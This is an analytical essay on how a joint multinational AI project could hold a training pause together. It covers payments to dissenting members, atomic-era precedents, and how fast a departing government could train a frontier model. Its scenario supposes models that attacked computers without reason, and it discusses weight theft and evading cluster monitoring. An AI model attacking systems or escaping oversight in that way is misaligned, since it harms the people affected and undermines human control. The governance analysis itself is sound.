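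The leaving cost keeps a full coalition together but does not ensure that one forms. In Grabisch and colleagues' process, countries join or leave one at a time, considering only their immediate gain. The full coalition forms only if country 4 moves first, which has a 19 percent chance. Otherwise the process still stops at two members. A joint AI project that already exists has overcome this difficulty, though a high leaving cost in its charter might have discouraged some governments from joining.

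A member's departure also does less damage to a coalition when that member cannot benefit from its former partners' restraint. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models agreements that need every member's consent to begin but that any single member can cancel for everyone. In this model, a full agreement always lasts once reached. The model also assumes that members can make side payments of any size. Without that assumption, full agreements would still last, but there would be much less reason to expect them to form.

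### What the others could pay for an AI pause

The ozone fund worked well partly because governments could measure the costs, such as the price of a new production line for refrigerators. Some losses from an AI pause are just as easy to price, but estimates of others depend on what a government believes about the future.

| What the dissenting member loses | What its partners could offer | The main weakness |
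|---|---|---|
| Income from its data center | Paid work for its chips, such as running existing models or forecasting the weather | Somebody has to check that the chips are not training a frontier model |
| Revenue from the next model | A larger share of revenue from existing models | Existing models may earn too little |
| Use of the next model in hospitals, laboratories and offices | More access to existing models | It may fear that the others will cut off access |
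| Its position in later research | Guaranteed places for its scientists and a guaranteed share of chips after the pause | The promise is worth little if it expects the pause never to end |
| Its advantage over a hostile neighbor | Security guarantees | Its leaders may not trust them |

Income from an idle data center is the easiest loss to replace, and the ozone fund's payments for enforced idleness are a direct model. A lost advantage over a neighbor is the hardest to replace. India and China could give up CFCs without falling behind because other chemicals kept food just as cold. A government that believes frontier AI will decide its security has no such substitute, and more hours on an older model will not make up for the loss. Pfluger doubts that the Montreal Protocol can be a model for problems without clear, feasible side payments and a balancing threat of sanctions. By that standard,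 it looks possible to pay a member to accept an AI pause if its main worry is money, but much harder if it fears war.

The form of the payment matters as much as its size. A payment that a member can keep after leaving also makes leaving more attractive. If the other nine governments give the tenth a copy of the project's best model, it can keep the copy when it leaves, and the copy may strengthen a restarted national program. Access through the project's own servers ends when membership ends, as do a share of future revenue, a place in later research, and the equity shares in AI designs that some proposals include. The Agreed Framework followed a similar rule, because North Korea was to receive the key nuclear components only after it had satisfied the inspectors.

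In the earlier example, the tenth government will accept a pause of six months but no longer. Each month of the pause costs it 1 if it stays and gains it 0.5 if it leaves, and leaving also costs it a fixed 9. With a twelve-month pause, staying would cost it 12, while leaving would cost it only 3, because it would gain 6 to set against the 9. The others would therefore have to pay it at least 9 to stay.

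Suppose that five of the other nine governments prefer staying to leaving by 3 each, and the remaining four by only 0.5 each. Together they could pay up to 17, which is more than the 9 needed. But if each paid an equal share of 1, the four would do better by leaving, and the project would have five dissenting members instead of one. Charging those four 0.5 each and the other five 1.4 each would work. If the five preferred staying by only 1 each, the nine could pay at most 7 in total. However they divided the payment, that would fund a pause of at most about ten and a half months.

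The other governments could also make the payment smaller. If the tenth government believed that they would resume training as soon as it left, it would expect to gain nothing from their restraint, and a payment of 3 would be enough for the full year. As with the four countries, a government that pays is in a much better position if the government it pays would also lose something by leaving.

### Whether payment rewards threats

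One objection is that paying a government that threatens to leave encourages others to make the same threat. Suppose that the tenth government really would leave and receives 9. Three others would have accepted the pause without payment, but after seeing the tenth government paid, they announce that they are considering withdrawal. The majority cannot tell which threats are real, so it pays all four, and the bill rises from 9 to 36. This could happen again at the next pause.

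Companies have responded to similar incentives. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn valuable credits by destroying HFC-23, so a company could profit by producing more of it. UNFCCC's *Decision 8/CMP.1* dealt with new factories seeking these credits. A member of an AI project might likewise build a data center mainly to be paid for leaving it idle. To discourage this, the project could set a cut-off date, as the ozone fund did, and compensate members only for chips installed before then.

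Paying every member by the same formula removes much of the reward for threatening to leave. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and others joined the ozone treaty before the London meeting, and they qualified for payments from its fund on the same basis as India and China, which had held out. An AI project could pay every member a fixed monthly amount for each idle chip, whether or not the member supported the pause, so a minister would get nothing extra by threatening to leave.

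The disadvantage is that a formula also pays governments that would have agreed without payment. If four members had data centers of the same size and the formula gave each of them 9, the bill would be 36 again. But the bill would not grow with the number of threats, and much of the money would go back to governments that had contributed it. The formula would also leave out losses unrelated to chips, so a government worried about its neighbor could still demand more.

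Formulas give members a reference point for the total, but members still bargain over it. Mantell reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that developing countries asked the ozone fund for $924 million for 2003 to 2005, while an expert task force put the need at $548 million to $600 million. Members settled on $573 million. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reports that India asked for $250 million to end its CFC production, which the World Bank estimated would cost $179 million. After four years of debate, the fund agreed to pay $82 million over ten years.

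Staged delivery addresses a different danger, that a member will take the money and leave anyway. In the twelve-month example, a government that received all 9 on the first day would have no further reason to stay, because it would still face a twelve-month pause and would accept only six months without payment. If the others instead pay 0.75 a month, staying is always at least as good for it as leaving. They could also pay 1.5 a month for the first six months, because it would accept the remaining six without payment. Monthly payments also protect the recipient, which can stop cooperating if a payment does not arrive. North Korea, by contrast, had to wait years for the reactors, the largest part of its reward.

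Payments that members agree on beforehand are the best defense against extortion. When governments write the charter, none of them knows which test will fail or who will want to keep training, so each can treat the payment formula as insurance against being the one that loses most. After an alarming test result, the government likely to object knows its position and can hold out for more. A prior agreement also makes it easier for the majority to refuse a minister who demands extra, because they can point out that the charter already sets the amount.

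The members still have to pay what they promised. In May, the ozone treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, using a method based on their reduction targets (TEAP 2026). By the time members met in Kigali in November, the panel had lowered the range to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The members agreed on $695 million, little more than half of the low end of that range, and $335 million of it was left over from earlier years. A government that had accepted an AI pause because of a payment formula could not wait three years for the next budget. Its partners could reassure it by putting the money for a full pause into a joint account when the project began, before anyone had a reason to withhold it.

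## British and French scientists who took wartime atomic knowledge home

A member's outside option depends partly on how much of the joint AI project it could rebuild at home, and the best historical test of this is the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, British and French scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs, or on a related reactor project in Canada. They returned home with knowledge but without reactors or factories. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, and France tested its first in 1960.

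The United States shut Britain out after the war, and France had never been a formal partner, so neither country left over a pause. The case is therefore evidence about the value of know-how, not about whether governments carry out threats to leave.

### What the Quebec Agreement let the British learn

Britain started ahead of the United States. In the summer of 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and when the Americans proposed a combined project that August, British officials did not reply. A year later the American effort had outgrown Britain's. John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to contribute to a merger. In January 1943 the Americans cut back the exchange of information. By June, work had stopped at the British-Canadian laboratory in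 Montreal, which needed heavy water that the Americans controlled.

Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt settled the dispute on August 19, 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) provided for "full and effective interchange of information and ideas" between scientists working in the same section of the field. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian had to approve any arrangements for sharing information about the design and operation of large plants. Neither government could inform a third country without the other's consent. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war.

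The British learned a great deal about bomb design. Their mission to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, included Rudolf Peierls, Otto Frisch, Klaus Fuchs and William Penney. Penney's main task was to predict the damage from the blast, according to the Nuclear Museum. Other British scientists worked on uranium enrichment in New York and California.

The scientists learned much less about making plutonium. The Manhattan Project told people only what they needed to know for their own task, and it kept the British away from the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. In May 1944 the Americans agreed to help the Montreal laboratory build a heavy-water reactor but withheld the details of plutonium chemistry. They supplied irradiated uranium and left the British to work out the chemistry themselves.

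An AI project could also divide the work this way to limit what each member's scientists take home, and so help protect a pause. But researchers who see only their own part of a system may find it harder to explain why it attacked computers it had no reason to attack, which could make the pause longer.

### The end of cooperation and the British decision

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their cooperation after the war. Roosevelt died the next April, and the promise did not bind his successor, Harry Truman. American officials could not find their copy of the agreement for years because somebody had filed it among a naval aide's papers. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing restricted atomic information even with allies. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written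 days before. The act took effect on January 1, 1947, and a week later a small group of British ministers approved developing a bomb.

Britain's national program began while its scientists were still working in the joint one. In November 1944, James Chadwick, John Cockcroft, Peierls and other senior members of the British team met in Washington to plan a research establishment at home. British staff in Montreal then designed a reactor that they later built in England. In November 1945 the British government announced, without consulting Canada, that the new establishment would be run by Cockcroft, who was then director of the Montreal laboratory. The laboratory's main reactor was still unfinished. Three months later Britain said that it would build its own reactor, and the Canadian minister C. D. Howe had his ambassador declare that nuclear cooperation between the two countries was over.

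Britain was therefore withdrawing people from one partnership while the United States was excluding it from another. A member government's engineers in a joint AI project might similarly plan a national program long before any minister mentions leaving.

### What knowledge saved and what Britain had to build

Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952, almost five years and nine months after ministers approved it. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years. Britain took longer even though it already knew how to make a bomb, mainly because it could afford only a much smaller effort. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion. Between January 1946 and March 1953, Britain spent £44 million on building nuclear weapons facilities, which was less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's cost at the exchange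 rates of the time, although that figure leaves out other British costs.

Wartime knowledge helped the British most with bomb design. Los Alamos had planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but discovered that this would not work. It then had to develop implosion, in which shaped explosives called lenses squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The British knew from the start that implosion worked. They copied the Nagasaki bomb as closely as they could, and their first test succeeded.

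| Part of the program | What the British already knew | What they still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | How the Nagasaki bomb worked | Manufacture the lenses, which arrived in 1952, and find nearly 500 staff instead of the 220 Penney had expected |
| Uranium metal | How to make it on a small scale | Build a £5.5 million factory, which produced its first metal in October 1948 |
| Production reactors | How to design research reactors | Build two large reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, between September 1947 and June 1951 |
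| Plutonium separation | A chemical process that the Montreal team had tried on 20 milligrams | Build a plant by April 1951, then spend months purifying its output |
| Uranium enrichment | Much of the theory and some American practice | Build a £14 million plant, which did not make bomb-grade uranium until 1954 |

The British separation process was better than the American one, which left the uranium hard to recover, and the British plant ran well for twelve years. But the reactors, where the British had the least experience, produced less plutonium than planned because of faulty calculations. Penney received his first shipment only in June 1952, four months before the test. Even after the test, Britain did not have a dependable arsenal. *First Waltz*, a history of the first British atomic bomb to enter service, describes the earliest ones as hand-crafted prototypes that the air force tested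 only after receiving them.

Much of what the scientists brought home was tacit knowledge, know-how that people cannot fully write down. Physicists had underestimated its importance. According to an article in The Independent, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people.

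Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons program, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. His best example is the Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device. Livermore was trying new designs while Britain was copying an old one, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it still suggests that documents are a poor substitute for experience.

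The Soviet case suggests that experienced people matter less than the money and factories a government is willing to commit. The Soviet Union had documents from Fuchs, who was spying for it, but not Fuchs himself, and it had to reinvent many American methods. It still built its industry and a bomb in four years, according to Dennis. Britain took longer, even though it had Fuchs and his colleagues in person.

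Skills can also disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented if designers stopped work and trained no successors. A six-month AI pause is far too short for skills to disappear this way, and staff would keep many of theirs by doing safety research, so a member that left during the pause would take home scientists who had forgotten very little.

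### The French scientists of the Montreal laboratory

French scientists knew much less about bombs than the British did. Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had worked in Paris with the physicist Frédéric Joliot. In 1940 they escaped to England with 26 cans of heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor. Both later worked in Montreal, as did Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not want French scientists in the American program, though Goldschmidt had already worked on plutonium in Chicago in 1942.

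Delime's doctoral thesis, *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945* (2022), describes an American memorandum of January 1945 that listed what the four Frenchmen still in the project could have learned. They knew where the Canadian sites were, how the heavy-water reactor worked, and some details of two Chicago reactors and of Hanford. According to the memorandum, it was very unlikely that any of them, except perhaps Halban, had current knowledge from outside his own research.

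Compartmentalization had apparently worked, but Groves was still worried. The Americans and British were preparing to offer France postwar talks on commercial uses of atomic energy. If Joliot refused, Groves recommended confining all four men in Canada and forbidding them to communicate with anyone. Chadwick and another British official doubted this would be legal.

Joliot made no demands that could have tested the plan. Halban had to leave the laboratory and stay in North America until 1946. The others had signed secrecy agreements and remained at work. When Goldschmidt visited Paris in April 1945, he had to telephone the American embassy each morning with his plans for the day. Joliot told Anderson that he understood the need for silence, but that it would not last forever and that the men had learned a lot. He also said that if the Americans and British would not work with France, it "would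 have to turn to Russia." Delime sees this as a hope that France would be included later, not an ultimatum. Churchill refused to share the secret with France, even after two of his ministers had proposed an alliance.

The French scientists had all left Canada by January 1946, much against Groves's wishes, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Manhattan Project*. Several formed the core of France's new atomic energy commission. Kowarski directed the building of its first reactor, which started up on December 15, 1948. Goldschmidt had developed a way to extract plutonium while in Montreal. Even if a secrecy agreement stopped him from handing over documents, he would hardly have chosen a method he knew would fail.

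The first French bomb exploded in the Sahara on February 13, 1960. French governments did not commit themselves to a bomb until the mid-1950s, so the eleven years between the first reactor and the test do not show how long the work took. Britain had two large plutonium reactors by mid-1951 and a bomb more than seven years before France. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, a French military website's enthusiastic summary of Delime's thesis, argues that France was better placed than Britain after the McMahon Act because it had never depended on the joint project, but these dates count against that. Britain's experience at Los Alamos probably accounts for some of its lead, though its earlier decision to build a bomb matters at least as much.

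### How exclusion encouraged national programs

In October 1946, British ministers were about to reject an enrichment plant as too expensive when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late. Bevin, who had resented the way his American counterpart talked to him, said that Britain had to have the plant "whatever it costs." Prime Minister Clement Attlee later explained that the United States might have withdrawn from Europe again, and that Britain could not take risks with its security in the meantime. Bertrand Goldschmidt thought that France, too, had essentially had to work alone because of its allies' secrecy, according to Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt, 1986* (1986).

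Exclusion was only one of Britain's reasons for building a bomb. Anderson had written during the war that Britain could not rely entirely on America if Russia or another power developed the bomb. Ministers approved a plutonium reactor in December 1945, more than seven months before Truman signed the McMahon Act. Britain would probably have wanted a bomb even if it had not been excluded, but exclusion made it harder to find an arrangement under which it might have settled for less.

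Britain and the United States came close to an agreement in 1949. The Americans offered to make bombs available for British use if Britain ended its own program. Britain thought a great power should not depend on others for such a weapon, but it offered to stop making bombs at home in return for a full exchange of information and American bombs stored in Britain under British control. Senior Americans objected, and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 helped end the talks. Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, and the United States resumed nuclear cooperation with it the next year. A member of a joint AI project would have less to lose by leaving if it expected its partners to take it back once it had succeeded alone.

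Withholding information also made the British program more dangerous. Neutrons distort the graphite in a reactor and store energy in it, a problem that had nearly shut down Hanford. In 1948 an American expert, Walter Zinn, visited Britain and gave its engineers crucial information about this, and they had to change the layout of graphite blocks that workers were already machining. The engineers had also wanted to cool the reactors with helium, which, unlike air, cannot feed a fire. American law did not allow its export for weapons production, so they used air. In 1957 one of the reactors caught fire, and both closed for good.

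If a member left an AI project over a pause, the other governments would have good reason to cut off its access to new models and to their chips. They would have much less reason to withhold what their researchers had learned about why models misbehave, because a former partner training alone would be even more dangerous if it had to rediscover each flaw itself. But some safety findings would also help it train better models, so the others would have to decide case by case what to share.

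### Weights can be copied, but chips must be obtained

A copy of a model's weights is the finished model, but a British scientist who remembered every detail of the Nagasaki bomb still had to build one. Even a bomb design and the fuel together may be less useful than copied weights. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and finds that this did little to speed up Pakistan's program because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon.

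To train a better model, though, the departing government would also need chips. As with reactors, knowing how to use them is not enough to make them. Britain could build its own reactors partly because it still had uranium. It had a contractual claim on ore from the Belgian Congo, and its stockpile grew so large that the Americans reopened talks and in January 1948 gave it some technical information in exchange for ore. Few countries can make advanced AI chips, so most departing governments would depend on foreign suppliers or on chips already within their borders. The tenth government, with a data center on its territory, is in the position Britain would have held in 1946 if one of the Hanford reactors had been in England.

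## What a departing government could build today and how dangerous it would be

Like Britain after the Second World War, a government that left a joint AI project today would take knowledge home but might lack the equipment to use it. Training a frontier model could take it anywhere from a few days to several years, depending mostly on how many chips it controlled.

| Input | What the departing government keeps | What the others can withhold | Time to replace what it loses |
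|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any copy it has made | Access through the project's servers | One training run: days with a huge data center, years with a small one |
| Chips | Those on its territory | New chips, memory and spare parts | About a year if it can buy them, many years if it has to make them |
| Power | Its own grid | Very little | Part of the same year of building |
| Algorithms | What its staff remember | Later discoveries | Unknown for one country alone |
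| Staff | Its own scientists, if they agree to return | Foreign colleagues | Unknown, and partly a matter of pay |
| AI systems that do research | Copies it can run at home, and public models | The project's newest models | Some months, until public models catch up |

### The weights

If the tenth government copied the weights before leaving, it could immediately run the system that had alarmed the others, without most of the researchers who were trying to explain its behavior.

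*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government help. In a joint project, one of the governments providing that help could steal the weights itself. Some proposals would make theft harder by dividing the weights among members. If the project prevents copying and cuts off a member's access when it leaves, that member has to train its own model.

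### Chips and power

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, which leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries.

Even China, which has a large chip industry, is far behind. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They worked out how much power the buildings could use from the cooling equipment, and which chips were probably inside from Huawei's sales. They estimated that the working chips equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common yardstick, in computing power, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14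 times as much computing power, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

A government that can buy chips could build something similar fairly quickly. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Chinese builders can complete 100 megawatts of data-center capacity in 12 months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's working capacity at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion, a sum many middle-sized countries could afford.

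Electricity is a smaller problem than chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's boom in power generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States. But China already has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States. It has only about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, so it has room for far more AI chips than it owns.

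A government that could not buy chips would take much longer. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Advanced AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China makes in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If a company of Huawei's size cannot replace foreign supplies within a few years, a country without a chip industry could not do so during a pause.

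But some chips would get through an embargo. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end is more than three times what Horinger has.

### How long a training run takes

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). These models included some of the most capable of their time. Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures.

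An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, which a large data center can supply quickly. The table also includes a run ten times larger, in case the joint project's best model was much bigger than most of Anthropic's.

| Computing power, in H100s | Example | Days for 10^26 operations | Days for 10^27 operations |
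|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130,000 | Colossus 2 | 3 | 26 |
| 81,000 | Huawei's Horinger site | 36 | 357 |
| 10,000 | A modest national cluster | 289 | 2,894 |

A data center with 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. That is a minimum, because developers also use chips for experiments and failed runs, and a new national program would probably have more failures than an experienced one.

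*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest could have used more computation. Nesov guessed that one of them used 3 × 10^26 operations, and thought that a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. These figures are a forum member's guesses, but the distinction between most models and the largest is sound, because the model that makes governments want to pause is likely to be among the largest.

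### Algorithms and the people who know them

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a government with a fourteenth of the project's chips could make up for the shortage with about 18 months of progress, if the project made none in that time. But the estimate describes the whole field, and a single country working in secret would probably progress more slowly.

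Scientists who go home could save their government much of that time. Companies evidently think so, because they guard their methods closely. When the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

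Know-how from a large project may be worth less in a small one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large training runs a great deal but help small ones little or not at all. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A government that could manage 10^25 operations would get most of the benefit, so the effect limits only the smallest programs.

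The pause itself could add to what a departing government knows. If researchers keep finding better algorithms but may not use them in large training runs, the unused gains accumulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that such gains can leak or be stolen, and that a developer that breaks the limit could catch up very fast. They still favor a limit, because the benefit of the extra time can outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress. They would prefer that it also restrict research on algorithms. For the nine governments, this would mean assigning the project's staff to study why the models attacked other computers instead of working on methods for training larger models.

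### AI systems that do research

A departing government could partly replace lost staff with AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures are rough because they are based on ratings by Claude models, but measurement error is unlikely to explain a rise that large.

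The other members could shut off this input within minutes by closing the government's accounts on the project's servers. The government could then run a copied model, if it had one, or the best downloadable models, which are mostly Chinese and some months behind the frontier. AI researchers also need chips to run on and for their experiments, so a country with few chips could use few of them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but attributes most recent gains to algorithms.

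### Three members with unequal threats

Suppose first that the dissenting member hosts most of the project's computing power, as the United States might. It could leave and train a model with 10^27 operations in under a month in a single data center. Its former partners could recall their scientists and stop selling it chipmaking equipment, but neither would slow it much during a six-month pause. They also could not credibly threaten to develop AI faster, since they would have at most 28 percent of the world's AI computing power even if China joined them. This member therefore has something close to a veto over the pause, unless it fears the technology as much as they do. However, private companies own most of the chips. Five American firms held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a government that wanted to resume training would need their cooperation or a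 law to compel it.

A country that makes chips but hosts few of them could threaten to stop supplying the project, but this would take longer to do harm. The installed chips would keep working, and the project doesn't need new ones for larger runs while it is pausing. The damage would come afterwards and in the wider economy, and it would fall unevenly. Epoch AI finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

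The supplier could do more harm by sending its chips elsewhere. About 32,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would match Horinger's computing power, so the supplier could equip a large data center at home with a small share of its output, though building one would take about a year. It could also sell to a rival outside the project. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200 chips exported to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But no country makes advanced chips alone, and the supplier's former partners could withhold the foreign designs and machines it would depend on.

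The third member is a mid-sized funder that pays a tenth of the budget, has sent a few dozen scientists and has 10,000 H100s at home. Its departure would inconvenience its partners, who would have to replace the money. Training a model with 10^26 operations would occupy all its chips for more than nine months, so it could not finish during a six-month pause. It would be more dangerous if it joined another program. *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is only 2.7 percentage points by one measure. Scientists who knew how the project worked could help a close rival that already had the chips catch up.

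The tenth government in the scenario falls between the host and the funder. If its data center is the size of Horinger, it could train a model using 10^26 operations in five weeks, well within the pause.

### How long the project would stay ahead

One argument for building a strong joint project is that its lead would let it pause for as long as everyone else needs to catch up. backslashN attributes similar reasoning to Plan A, a proposal in which developers publish their algorithms while inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to use them. Smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous as algorithms improve, so the plan can slow AI only for a limited time. Another participant in the thread concluded from Anthropic's figures that the pause could not last as long as the plan's creators had assumed.

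The next table shows estimates of how soon each departing government could match the project's best model. The estimates assume that the government starts with the project's current methods but not its weights, improves those methods sixfold a year and wastes no computing power, so the real times would be longer.

| Departing member | If the best model took 10^26 operations | If it took 10^27 operations |
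|---|---|---|
| Host of most of the computing power | 3 days | 26 days |
| The tenth government, with a data center like Horinger | 5 weeks | 10 months |
| Chip supplier that first has to build such a data center | 12 months | 14 months |
| Funder with 10,000 H100s | 9 months | 2 years |

The funder would spend about 18 months of its two years improving its methods, then start a training run of less than seven months. If its methods did not improve at all, it would need eight years to build the same model. If any of these governments had copied the weights, the project would have no lead over that government from the start.

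A lead of nine months or more is more than enough for a six-month pause, but not for the pause of several years that Lifland thinks necessary. Rivals outside the project also limit the pause. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a rival 7 points behind would need about six months to reach the paused project. If such a rival exists, a small funder's departure has little effect on how long the others can safely pause.

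Leads may also be getting shorter. OpenAI published loss figures, which measure how badly a model predicts text, for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the previous years. At that rate, a gap in loss that once took a year to close would take about seven weeks. The finding is based on one company's models, tested on its own code. A follower would match the speed only if it had the methods and chips behind it, and a member that had just left the project would have the methods.

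### Why a lone program might be more dangerous

A program that starts behind may cut corners to catch up, and it would have fewer people to check its work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government-run project have a board of technical experts that can refuse a training run, a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe, a protected way for staff to dissent, and checkpoints at which developers must show that going further is safe. A joint project could divide this work among ten countries. A government that has just left because it objected to a pause is unlikely to start by creating a board with the power to order one.

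Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. The other governments might spot a new data center's cooling towers in satellite images, but they could not see how its models behaved in tests.

A departing government would not need an especially large model to cause trouble. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June. The funder could complete a run of that size in a month.

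### Whether falling behind makes people take risks

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested whether racers become reckless when they fall behind. Participants were recruited online and paired as rival companies, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

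The results supported neither of the hypotheses the two researchers registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

The result in the title is weak and comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, the same coefficients imply a small effect in the opposite direction.

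The rival's behavior had a clearer effect. For a player who was level in the race and had last chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the nine governments might resume training in response to the tenth than that the tenth would be reckless because it was behind. Even this analogy is loose, because the players were individuals risking small sums, they could not negotiate or pause, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their design leaves out disasters that affect everyone.

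### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

A model from December 2025 deals with exactly that kind of disaster. In Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, with probability π, gets a safe system worth *V*. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss *D*. If the follower gets a share *S* of the value, the payoffs are

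leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Each country therefore wants to deploy first as soon as *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), however bad the catastrophe would be. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region.

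In an invented example, suppose *I* is 10, π is 80 percent, *D* is 100 and *S* is zero. The countries race once the prize is worth 12.5, but deployment is worth its risk only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. If the catastrophe becomes twice as bad, the threshold for worthwhile deployment rises to 62.5, while the threshold for racing stays at 12.5. Tan concludes that smaller disasters, or "warning shots," will not stop a race either.

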